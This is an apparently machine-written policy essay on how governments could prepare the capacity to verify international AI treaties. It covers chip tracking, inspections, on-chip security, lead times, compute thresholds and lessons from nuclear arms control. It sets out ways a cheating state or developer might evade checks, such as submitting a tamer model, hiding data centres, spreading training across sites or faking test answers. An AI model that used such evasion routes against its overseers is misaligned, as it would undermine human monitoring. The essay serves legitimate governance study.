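# Keeping government technical capacity ahead of frontier AI for verification

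## What verification asks of a government

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping to it. Governments have done this for decades with nuclear missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been asking how governments could do the same with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For example, they ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was following a shared rule on AI development. The rules would mostly concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. Treaties of this kind are so far only proposals.

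Two rivals may both prefer shared restraint to a race, but race anyway because neither can see what the other is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which US Vice President Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, had no firm answer because China might carry on. Verification that reliably detects cheating makes restraint less risky. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, points out that it also deters cheating and lets honest states show that they are honest.

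*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical rule that would require developers to test how much each large new model could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the test showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to fix it before releasing the model widely. Checking that a foreign company has obeyed such a rule is much harder than stating it.

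### Verification, monitoring and evaluation

The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), written by a panel of government experts, defines verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Arms control specialists often separate the collection of information from the judgement. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, Ifft calls gathering data "monitoring" and reserves "verification" for the judgement about compliance, which governments make at the political level. Inspectors may therefore report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". This keeps their visits less confrontational and allows for the possibility that a sound judgement needs evidence they never saw.

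Popular usage merges monitoring and verification. Harack and colleagues also use "verification" broadly, to mean the whole process, with monitoring as the continuing collection of information within it. The distinction still matters for staffing. An engineer doing monitoring can produce a log showing that a data centre drew more power than its declared work can explain. Other people have to decide whether the log proves a breach and whether to accuse another state because of it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, say that any successful system needs technical, political and diplomatic expertise.

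Evaluation, by contrast, means testing a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. The weapons test in the example is an evaluation. Baker and colleagues warn against confusing a good test with the ability to apply it. A government could have a perfect test but no way to run it without exposing the company's secrets, or it could be unaware that an untested model exists. A Verifier might also establish beyond doubt that a model passed a test that measured the wrong thing. How to write technical rules that achieve their policy purpose remains an open problem, which verification does not solve.

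### The two parties and their methods

In the usual terms, which come from computer security, the Prover is the party showing that it complies and the Verifier is the party checking. Under a domestic rule, the Prover would be a company and the Verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, the Prover would normally be a government, answerable for the companies on its territory, and the Verifier would be another government or an international body. Most reciprocal agreements would put each government in both roles, so each has to prepare both to check and to be checked. Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover follows the agreed procedures while looking for ways around them, and will cheat if it can get away with it.

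Some methods work without the Prover's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and classes five as unilateral: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need the Prover's cooperation. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and the other two, location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, depend on agreed features in the chips themselves.

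Unilateral methods were enough for the early nuclear arms treaties, because satellites can count missile silos, but they would not be enough for the weapons-test rule. A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether its chips are running a tested model or an untested one. Espionage might occasionally reveal this, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to say so without exposing the spy. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. They give unilateral methods a supporting role, as a cross-check on what the Prover has declared.

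Whatever a Prover reveals to show compliance may also help a rival. Harack and colleagues are not very worried about inspectors walking through a data centre. Inspectors would see the layout, hardware and cabling, which they are there to check, and would be very unlikely to learn secrets just by looking. The models, data and code are far more sensitive.

### Why chips are the point of control

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute (the specialised chips and the calculations done on them). Data and algorithms are files that anyone who holds them can copy while leaving the original in place, so a Prover can hardly demonstrate that it kept no copy. A Verifier can count chips, because each is a physical object in one place and the world contains a finite number of them. Every chip it accounts for leaves fewer for secret work. Baker and colleagues considered counting electrical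 power instead, but rejected it because too much of the economy uses power for other purposes.

The chip industry's concentration also helps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. The paper also cites the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are less well accounted for. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI, which searched only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total.

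This advantage will probably erode. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware that a given capability requires, and small facilities are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. As violations require less hardware, they expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of an enforcement system to fail. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could hold back a particular capability forever. They limit their scheme to "large-scale" compute use, defined as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and see its purpose as overseeing whichever systems are newest while everyone else prepares defences.

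### Checking what is declared and finding what is not

Organisations with large computing clusters first declare, confidentially, what they own and what they run on it. The Verifier then has two jobs: to check that declared use is as claimed and obeys the rule, and to check that there is no undeclared use. Baker and colleagues split each job in two, and the table applies the four resulting checks to the weapons-test rule.

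| Check | What the Verifier must establish | How a Prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declarations are accurate | The model submitted for testing is the one the company trained and now offers to the public | Submit a tamer model |
| 1.B: declared use obeys the rule | The model passed the test | Release it openly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval |
| 2.A: known data centres do no undeclared work | All large-scale use of the declared chips is accounted for | Run an untested model on chips listed as idle |
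| 2.B: there are no undeclared data centres | No large stock of chips is missing from the declarations | Run the untested model in a building that nobody has listed |

If all four hold, no large-scale breach can have taken place. If one is weak, the other three offer little comfort, because a sensible cheat picks the easiest route. Suppose a regime would catch 95% of violations on three of the checks and 30% on the fourth. Its real detection rate is then about 30%. (A Prover could also spread a violation thinly over several checks, which Baker and colleagues would counter by setting the threshold for each one lower.)

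The two jobs differ in kind because the Verifier can check a list of records by random sampling, but can't find a hidden data centre that way because it isn't on any list. Cankaya and colleagues, who design a device for checks 1.A and 2.A, calculate what sampling can achieve. If a fraction *p* of a Prover's records is false and the Verifier examines *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance, however many records there are in total.

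The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in practice concentrated on declared nuclear material in declared facilities until 1991, when Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the agency needed stronger legal authority to look for undeclared activity, and that its board approved a model agreement for that purpose in 1997. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses.

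To carry out the four checks they propose six verification layers. A layer is a largely independent source of assurance which, fully built, could cover all four checks by itself:

1. On-chip security features, built into AI chips, would keep a trustworthy trace of what the chips have run.
2. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips, for confidential comparison with the declared work.
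3. Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done.
4. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations, and a reason to use it.
5. Interviews would let the Verifier question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence activities would gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations.

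The personnel-based layers could start fairly soon, but the technical ones need much more development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that hardware methods are feasible in principle, but that some are more mature than others.

### What a government needs to check one rule

Suppose the rule is in force and a company abroad declares that its new model has passed. To check this, the Verifier's government needs six things, which together make up its technical capacity.

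A government first needs legal powers, because verifiers have nothing to check without declarations. Each party must be able to compel its companies to report their clusters and what they run on them, admit inspectors, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The United Nations panel noted that some states have serious trouble monitoring private actors on their territory. Such a state would make a poor Prover even if it acted in good faith.

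Verification also requires access to more than the finished product. Baker and colleagues propose that declarations include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and the company's most valuable secret), the training code, and the data used in training and while the model is in use. A Verifier who tests only the public version cannot see private uses, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test and fake the answers. The Verifier also needs to be able to enter buildings and talk to staff.

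The people a government needs include machine learning specialists who can run and interpret the weapons test, hardware security engineers, inspectors, intelligence analysts, lawyers and diplomats. Inspectors will always be scarce relative to the millions of chips in use, so Harack and colleagues would reserve inspectors for an initial check of each site, repeat visits after maintenance or a challenge, and random inspections.

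Verification may take computing power, a need that is easy to overlook. To confirm that the declared training run produced the declared model, a Verifier may have to repeat parts of the run on chips that it trusts. Those chips need secure premises, because the Verifier wants to examine the model but the Prover wants to prevent its theft. The proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and then monitor continuously. It would receive the model and release little more than a pass or fail result. Harack and colleagues admit that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build such a facility to the necessary standard.

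The instruments are the taps, power meters, tamper-proof enclosures and the tests themselves. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret so that developers cannot prepare a model for the exact questions. The Prover will then want proof that the secret part is a test and not a way of extracting information, which requires another tool.

None of these components is much use alone. For example, a government with skilled testers but no right of entry can test only what a company chooses to hand over. Each component also has its own lead time, the delay between deciding to build it and being able to rely on it.

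### Keeping up and planning ahead

Harack and colleagues conclude that, because AI may advance extremely fast, states may need to make substantial efforts to keep up with the technological frontier and to "plan ahead for the potential political demands of tomorrow". Their summary gives this advice in one sentence, but keeping up and planning ahead are separate tasks.

A government has to know what the newest AI systems can do, how developers build them and how a cheat might hide them, and that knowledge goes out of date. Recent "reasoning" models, for example, do much more of their computing while answering questions than earlier models did, so a Verifier that watched only training runs would miss a growing share of the computing.

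To plan ahead for verification, a government has to forecast politics as well as technology. Leaders who have never discussed an AI treaty may suddenly want one, perhaps after an accident. They will choose which activities it covers, how sure they must be that others comply, and how much expense, loss of secrecy and delay they will accept for that certainty. An expert on the latest models has no special insight into these choices. A government could follow the frontier closely and still prepare for the wrong agreement. It could also forecast the agreement correctly but have only instruments designed for five-year-old chips.

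Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to weapons facilities or other sensitive military sites. This is a planning matter that does not depend on what current models can do. A government that builds its largest AI cluster inside a military base may be unable to admit foreign inspectors when it later wants a treaty.

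## Deciding how early to start

Keeping AI data centres away from military bases costs little if a government plans for it early enough. Most other preparation is expensive, and a finance ministry will ask why it should pay to verify a treaty that nobody has signed.

The case for starting early rests on three premises: verification capacity takes months or years to build, AI changes a great deal in that time, and the chance to make an agreement may come with too little warning to build the capacity then. If all three are true, a government that waits for negotiations to begin will have no tools, or only tools designed for older systems. The evidence for these premises is uneven. Researchers constantly measure the pace of AI, but the lead times are expert guesses and the claim about politics rests on historical analogies.

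### How long the parts take

Harack and colleagues think that off-chip devices, such as network taps, might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. New on-chip mechanisms would take several years. A finished design is of little use until manufacturers have built it into new chips and those chips make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. They estimate that a full system for checking rules on what data centres train and run would take a few years if governments make a serious effort.

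The case for starting early is mostly about rules on data-centre computing. According to the same assessment, states cannot yet verify such rules but could after five years of serious work. They can already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, and the same five years would improve the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

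Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask which mechanisms a government could set up quickly if it had the political will, and which need a lot of "serial time". Serial time goes on steps that have to follow one another, so doubling the budget does not halve it. They put these on the list of work to begin early:

- Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.
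- Making new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to fill the world's stock.
- Chips that can run models but can't practically train them would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to mass-produce. They may turn out to be impossible.
- A data centre that both sides trust could take years of collaboration, because each side needs confidence that no company in the supply chain has hidden a weakness in the hardware.
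- Protecting model weights from the most capable states could take many years.

They also want governments to start tracking AI chips and the supply chain behind them. The work is not technically hard, but it is difficult to do retroactively. A ministry that hires a hundred more clerks in 2029 will still struggle to reconstruct who resold which chips in 2026.

Harack and colleagues estimate that retrofitted devices could take several months, while Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years. The estimates differ partly because the first is a best case for narrow-purpose hardware, and the second is for a processor that must survive attack by a well-funded state. The longer estimate is safer for planning. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research has made substantial progress, so a Verifier may not be able to rely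 on a device that is ready in six months. All these numbers are the researchers' judgements about equipment that nobody has yet deployed at scale.

Some capacity needs hardly any lead time. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up security cameras immediately, if the host let them in. More generally, they argue that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This somewhat weakens the case for starting early, since an unprepared government would still have something to propose. But it would have to ask its rival to accept far more intrusion than a government with working instruments would need.

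### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. At the current rate, the best score would rise about 28 points during a two-year build, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 (126 points) and its GPT-5.2 of December 2025 (153).

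The trend line, extended to 12 November 2026, gave 168 points, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that week, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. That is six points above the line, or about five months early. Some of the difference may come from a change in the index's method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists on 4 November. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, to 169 in the November newsletter.

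The index is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do outside a test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* includes the caveat that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check.

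For a government worried about a particular danger, a narrower measure may be more useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a 24-month build, the older rate implies tasks 8 times as long and the newer one about 34 times as long, so the revision raised the forecast for a two-year plan about fourfold in three months.

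At first, only a few companies have frontier models, so a verification regime can concentrate on those companies. This changes once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reaches the same level. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The time between a frontier model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it is therefore a useful measure of how long a government has.

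AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

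Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research study, also on cyber tasks. For general AI performance, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing a lag of four to eight months. Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough check. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, and its developer had promised to publish the weights at the end of that month. A closed model had passed that score in early March, almost five months before the promised release.

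AISI warns that its result is not a forecast. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and open-weight developers may take longer to match those. Once they match a capability, cost is unlikely to slow its spread. On tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro.

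### Openings that come without notice

Baker and colleagues note that even rival governments cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They can imagine an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or an alarming experiment having the same effect. Research done beforehand would then determine whether governments have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

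Two crises are too few to show how much warning leaders will have, and the history of arms control, covered in the next section, is a better test. But the premise matters even if it is uncertain. Suppose an opening lasts 12 months and the agreement depends on an instrument that takes 24 months to build. A government already halfway through the build can have the instrument ready before the opening closes. A government that starts on the day of the crisis will be a year late, and may have to settle for a weaker agreement or none.

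### Working out the latest start date

A simple formula combines these figures. Let *A* be the date when a frontier model first has some worrying capability, *S* the number of months until an open-weight model matches it, and *L* the lead time of the build. If the capacity has to be working by the time the capability spreads, then:

latest start = *A* + *S* − *L*

If *S* is 4 to 7 months, a 24-month build must start 17 to 20 months before the capability appears, while a 6-month build can start between 2 months before and 1 month after. The table applies the formula to the estimates above, with "several months" taken as 6 months and "a few years" as 36.

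| What a government builds | Lead time | Latest start, relative to the capability's first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chip devices, best case (Harack and colleagues) | 6 months | 2 months before to 1 month after |
| Secure processors added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 12 to 36 months | 5 to 32 months before |
| A working system for data-centre rules (Harack and colleagues) | 36 months | 29 to 32 months before |
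| New secure chips in wide use (Scher and Thiergart) | 24 to 60 months | 17 to 56 months before |

Only a government that can build in six months could wait for a capability to appear and then react. Anything that takes longer to build has to be started before the capability appears. At 14 index points a year, a government that commits 17 to 20 months ahead is preparing for a model 20 to 23 points beyond the best one it can see. That is about the gap between OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When o1 came out, few people could have described Fable 5 in any detail.

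The formula also works forwards from a start date. A 24-month build that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, in time only for capabilities that first appear after May 2028, or after August 2028 if they spread in four months. Anything that appears earlier will have spread before the build is complete, whatever the government now decides.

These dates depend on several assumptions, and most of the likely errors would make the true deadline earlier:

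- The formula treats the spread to open-weight models as the deadline. If the danger comes from the first developer's own use of the model, *S* is zero and the 24-month build must start a full 24 months ahead. Developers also have models that they have not released, so a capability may exist for some time before outsiders can see it.
- It takes the lag on cyber tasks as the lag for everything. AISI says explicitly that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.
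- The lead time runs from the day when work starts in earnest. A year spent getting a budget through parliament makes a 24-month build a 36-month one.
- Someone has to know *A*, which nobody does. If a forecast could be wrong by a year in either direction, a cautious government would start the 24-month build 29 to 32 months before the forecast date.

One likely error would instead mean governments have longer, because *S* will grow if open-weight developers struggle to match the jumps of April 2026.

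### How a compute threshold ages

Rules on AI often apply only above a certain amount of training compute, because large training runs are easier to find and tend to produce the most capable models. If a threshold is fixed on the day of signing, it becomes less useful every year as training methods improve. Write *C*₀ for the compute that a given capability requires when the rule is signed, and *g* for the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. After *t* years the same capability requires

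*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

A rule that still applies only above *C*₀ will not cover training runs between *C*(*t*) and *C*₀, even though any of them can now produce the model that worried the negotiators.

How fast this happens depends on *g*, and published estimates of it vary widely. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, which makes *g* roughly 2.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3.

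The three estimates measure slightly different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *The Price of Progress* used what customers pay to run models, and found that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Looking only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware left a factor of about 3. This measures the efficiency gain in running models, which may not equal the gain in training them.

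The newest estimate is much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year when the training data and model size stay the same. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 a year, or by half every two months. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The 60× figure is an average across levels, with weights that the author admits are subjective.

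| Yearly gain *g* | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 63% | 39% | 4.9 years |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 7 months |

The figure of 1.6 is best read as a floor because it was estimated with data and model size held constant, and a state secretly training a forbidden model could use better data and a different model size. As a latecomer, that state could also copy published methods, so the catch-up rate that MIRI tries to measure is closer to what a Verifier needs to know. But MIRI's figure rests on subjective weights, which makes it a poor basis for a treaty. A factor of 3 is a reasonable planning value, though it may prove too low.

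*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites the same research group's finding that new algorithms help more as models get larger. A small hidden project would then gain less from them than a frontier company does, which is somewhat reassuring for Verifiers.

The yearly efficiency gain can greatly change what monitoring equipment must be able to detect. Suppose that a forbidden capability requires 9,000 chips today and that the equipment will take two years to install. If the number of chips needed is divided by 3 each year, the equipment must detect a cluster of 1,000 chips when it is switched on. At a yearly gain of 1.6, it must detect a cluster of 3,500. At 60, it would have to detect a cluster of three, which no inspectorate will ever do. Satellites have a higher detection limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A capability that takes 100,000 H100s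 today would fall below that limit in about two years at a gain of 3, and in about five at 1.6. Better chips would shorten both periods.

None of this matters much if a rule applies to whichever systems are newest, as in the scheme by Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart point out that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most compute, so the largest clusters will probably keep producing the best models. A rule of this kind can therefore keep targeting large clusters for years.

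Distributed training makes verification harder because developers can use chips in several places for a single training run. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that imply it used between 49,000 and 78,000 chips. A state trying to avoid notice could spread its chips much more widely. For example, ten sites with 5,000 chips each would have 50,000 in total, but a rule that applied only to sites with more than 10,000 would miss them all. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that such training will lose almost no efficiency. If they are right, a threshold has to apply to a country's total rather than to each site, and the Verifier has to watch fairly small data centres.

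Developers can also get better results from a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each task. In the Lyptus Research study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. This gain required no further training, so no training threshold would have detected it.

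Training compute has already failed once as a ranking of capability. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company took a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150 on the capabilities index against 138 for its predecessor. A threshold set between the two would have caught the weaker model and let the stronger one through. (Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, so this may have been an exception.)

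Limits on running models would also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a treaty capped a country's chips to limit its AI workforce, that workforce could still grow as newer chips replaced older ones.

### Reasons to wait

The faster AI changes, the more likely it is that a tool built today will be useless by the time a treaty arrives. For example, in their November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart built one of their three main scenarios around a cap on the size of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They noted that later agreements might have to cover other stages. Within a year, it was clear from GPT-5 that a developer could overtake a model with a bigger training run by working on those other stages. A tool that could detect only large pre-training runs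 would have lost much of its value before anyone had finished testing it.

Only some verification tools go out of date quickly. One proposed method, which identifies what chips are doing from their power draw and data traffic, needs new reference measurements and renewed access to the Prover's code whenever a distinctly new type of work appears. Model evaluations also go out of date quickly. Chip registers, legal powers to inspect and a data centre that both sides trust depend much less on current AI methods. Harack and colleagues expect control of hardware to stay relevant however AI methods change, since all of them need hardware to run on. A government can therefore build the longer-lasting parts early and leave the others until an agreement is in sight, while keeping a few people in practice at building them.

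Fast change does make it less dangerous to let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart observe that secrets inspectors learn on a visit may be worthless within months or a couple of years.

Another worry is that early preparation will lock in bad rules, because officials who have paid for equipment that measures training compute will want a treaty about training compute. Early measures can also do harm directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest much wider American export controls on chip technology as one way to keep AI hardware in fewer hands, but concede that these could speed up China's own chip production. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power.

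Much of this worry is about the rules, not the capacity to check them. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule. The Verifier has to establish which models, data and code a Prover used, and can then run whatever test the agreement specifies. A government can work on that shared part without choosing a threshold. If it does choose one, the formula for *C*(*t*) is a reason to write regular revisions into the agreement from the start. The objection still applies to features built into chips, because a mistake there lasts as long as the chips do. Devices that engineers can attach to existing hardware and later remove are a safer first purchase.

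The hardest objection to answer is that AI may soon do the work. If AI systems can design a secure processor in a week, a government that spends two years on it now is wasting money. There is evidence that AI already speeds up programming. Epoch AI found that the people who write Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of their working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

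But design is only part of the lead time. In a hypothetical 24-month build, design and programming might take the first 8 months, and manufacturing, installation and checking by both sides the next 16. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to about 17 months, and the latest start would still be 10 to 13 months before the capability appears. Research may also speed up less than one would expect from the number of AI workers. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

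The same AI would also speed up frontier development. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI may take over the search for better training methods relatively early, because it is purely intellectual work whose results go straight into the next training run. That would raise *g* and bring *A* forward while chip factories, inspectors and parliaments continued at roughly their present speed. Waiting for AI makes sense for analysis software and evaluation code, which a government may be able to produce in weeks when it needs them, but makes little sense for the trusted data centre, which two governments that distrust each other would still have to site, build and inspect together.

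## What earlier arms control shows about preparing in advance

No government has yet verified an AI treaty, so the evidence on whether early preparation helps comes mostly from nuclear arms control. For decades, governments funded methods for verifying agreements that did not yet exist, and some of those agreements were later reached.

### The missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *Looking Back* (Gottemoeller, 2007), it was the first treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors work in each other's countries.

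*The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study by Toivanen, uses this treaty to argue for early preparation. Its central finding is that technical preparedness had an important effect, "but only after a period of latency". Researchers had developed the verification methods before negotiators raised the subject, so they were available once the politics shifted. Toivanen adds that a government can use such methods to shape its negotiating position and a treaty's text, as well as to detect cheating. Livermore develops verification technology, and the US Energy Department, which funds much of that work, paid for the study, so both have an interest in this finding.

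The US Congress's science advisers gave a less flattering account in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991). Decades of Soviet refusals had persuaded American agencies that extensive inspections would never happen, so they had paid for relatively little outside research on how to do them. Engineers developed the equipment while the diplomats were already talking, and some of it later still:

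- In late 1983, three years into the talks, Sandia National Laboratories began to study a "portal", a monitored gate through which everything leaving a missile factory would have to pass. The Defense Secretary's office had asked for the study.
- In late 1986 Sandia focused on a particular design, and the government gave it three months to build a full-scale demonstration.
- Only after the signing did American engineers finish a neutron detector that helped to tell the banned SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which had one.
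- In March 1990 the two sides were still arguing about whether an outsized X-ray machine, meant to scan railcars leaving the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, was ready for use.

The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the quarrel over the X-ray machine as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The dispute ended within the month, after the Americans agreed to technical and operational changes, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

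The two accounts are compatible. By the mid-1980s American laboratories had ideas and skilled people, but little finished equipment. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (Baker, Hart and Doherty, 1983), prepared by Pacific-Sierra Research for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, had already outlined a detailed system that relied on visiting teams. Sandia National Laboratories had been developing equipment to protect and track nuclear material since 1970, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). Sandia's demonstration site became the prototype for the portal at Votkinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the laboratories' quick response to this existing base and to modest long-term funding from the Energy Department. But preparations to operate the portals began in earnest only after the treaty was signed, according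 to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

Many of the inspectors needed only simple tools. The Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit* describes more than 100 Americans preparing to visit 133 Soviet and East European sites with tape measures, flashlights, scales and cameras. Gottemoeller points out that a total ban also made the treaty easier to verify, since inspectors did not have to check the number of missiles against a limit. AI inspectors will have fewer such shortcuts, because they cannot tell two training runs apart with a tape measure, as they could with missiles.

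The laboratories were again unprepared for the next treaty. By 1988, talks on long-range missiles were moving quickly, and verification researchers were trying to catch up. The United States had for a time wanted to ban mobile long-range missiles altogether, but once the talks turned to limiting them, inspectors would need to tell a permitted missile from an illegal extra one. American researchers developed a tag of clear plastic and reflective particles that formed a unique pattern when painted onto a missile. It was not ready to show to the Soviets until December 1989.

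The Office of Technology Assessment found that official policy steered even long-term research, because policymakers did not want to seem to undercut their own positions. A government that works this way will prepare only for the treaties it already wants. The office also found that nobody was in charge of the research as a whole, and Congress's auditors at the GAO called for a national list of verification requirements, with funding to match. The two main agencies spent about $165 million on research in 1990, and GAO's *Arms Control* cites a Pentagon estimate that five treaties would need about $1.4 billion over the following three years.

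### Test bans before and after the tools existed

When leaders first wanted a nuclear test ban, they did not think they could verify one. Scientists later became able to verify a ban, but for decades leaders did not agree to it.

Between 1958 and 1963 the leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union apparently all favoured a ban on all nuclear tests. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that underground tests were the obstacle. Seismometers can record the shock from an explosion, but they also record about ten earthquakes a day as strong as Rainier, the first fully contained underground test, which the United States carried out in September 1957. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958, Rainier was the only underground test they had to learn from, and even that evidence was disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission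 had announced that instruments detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

The Geneva experts recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, but nobody built it. The three governments also failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal. Richards and Zavales judge that the poor reputation of seismic monitoring "helped strongly" to prevent a full ban.

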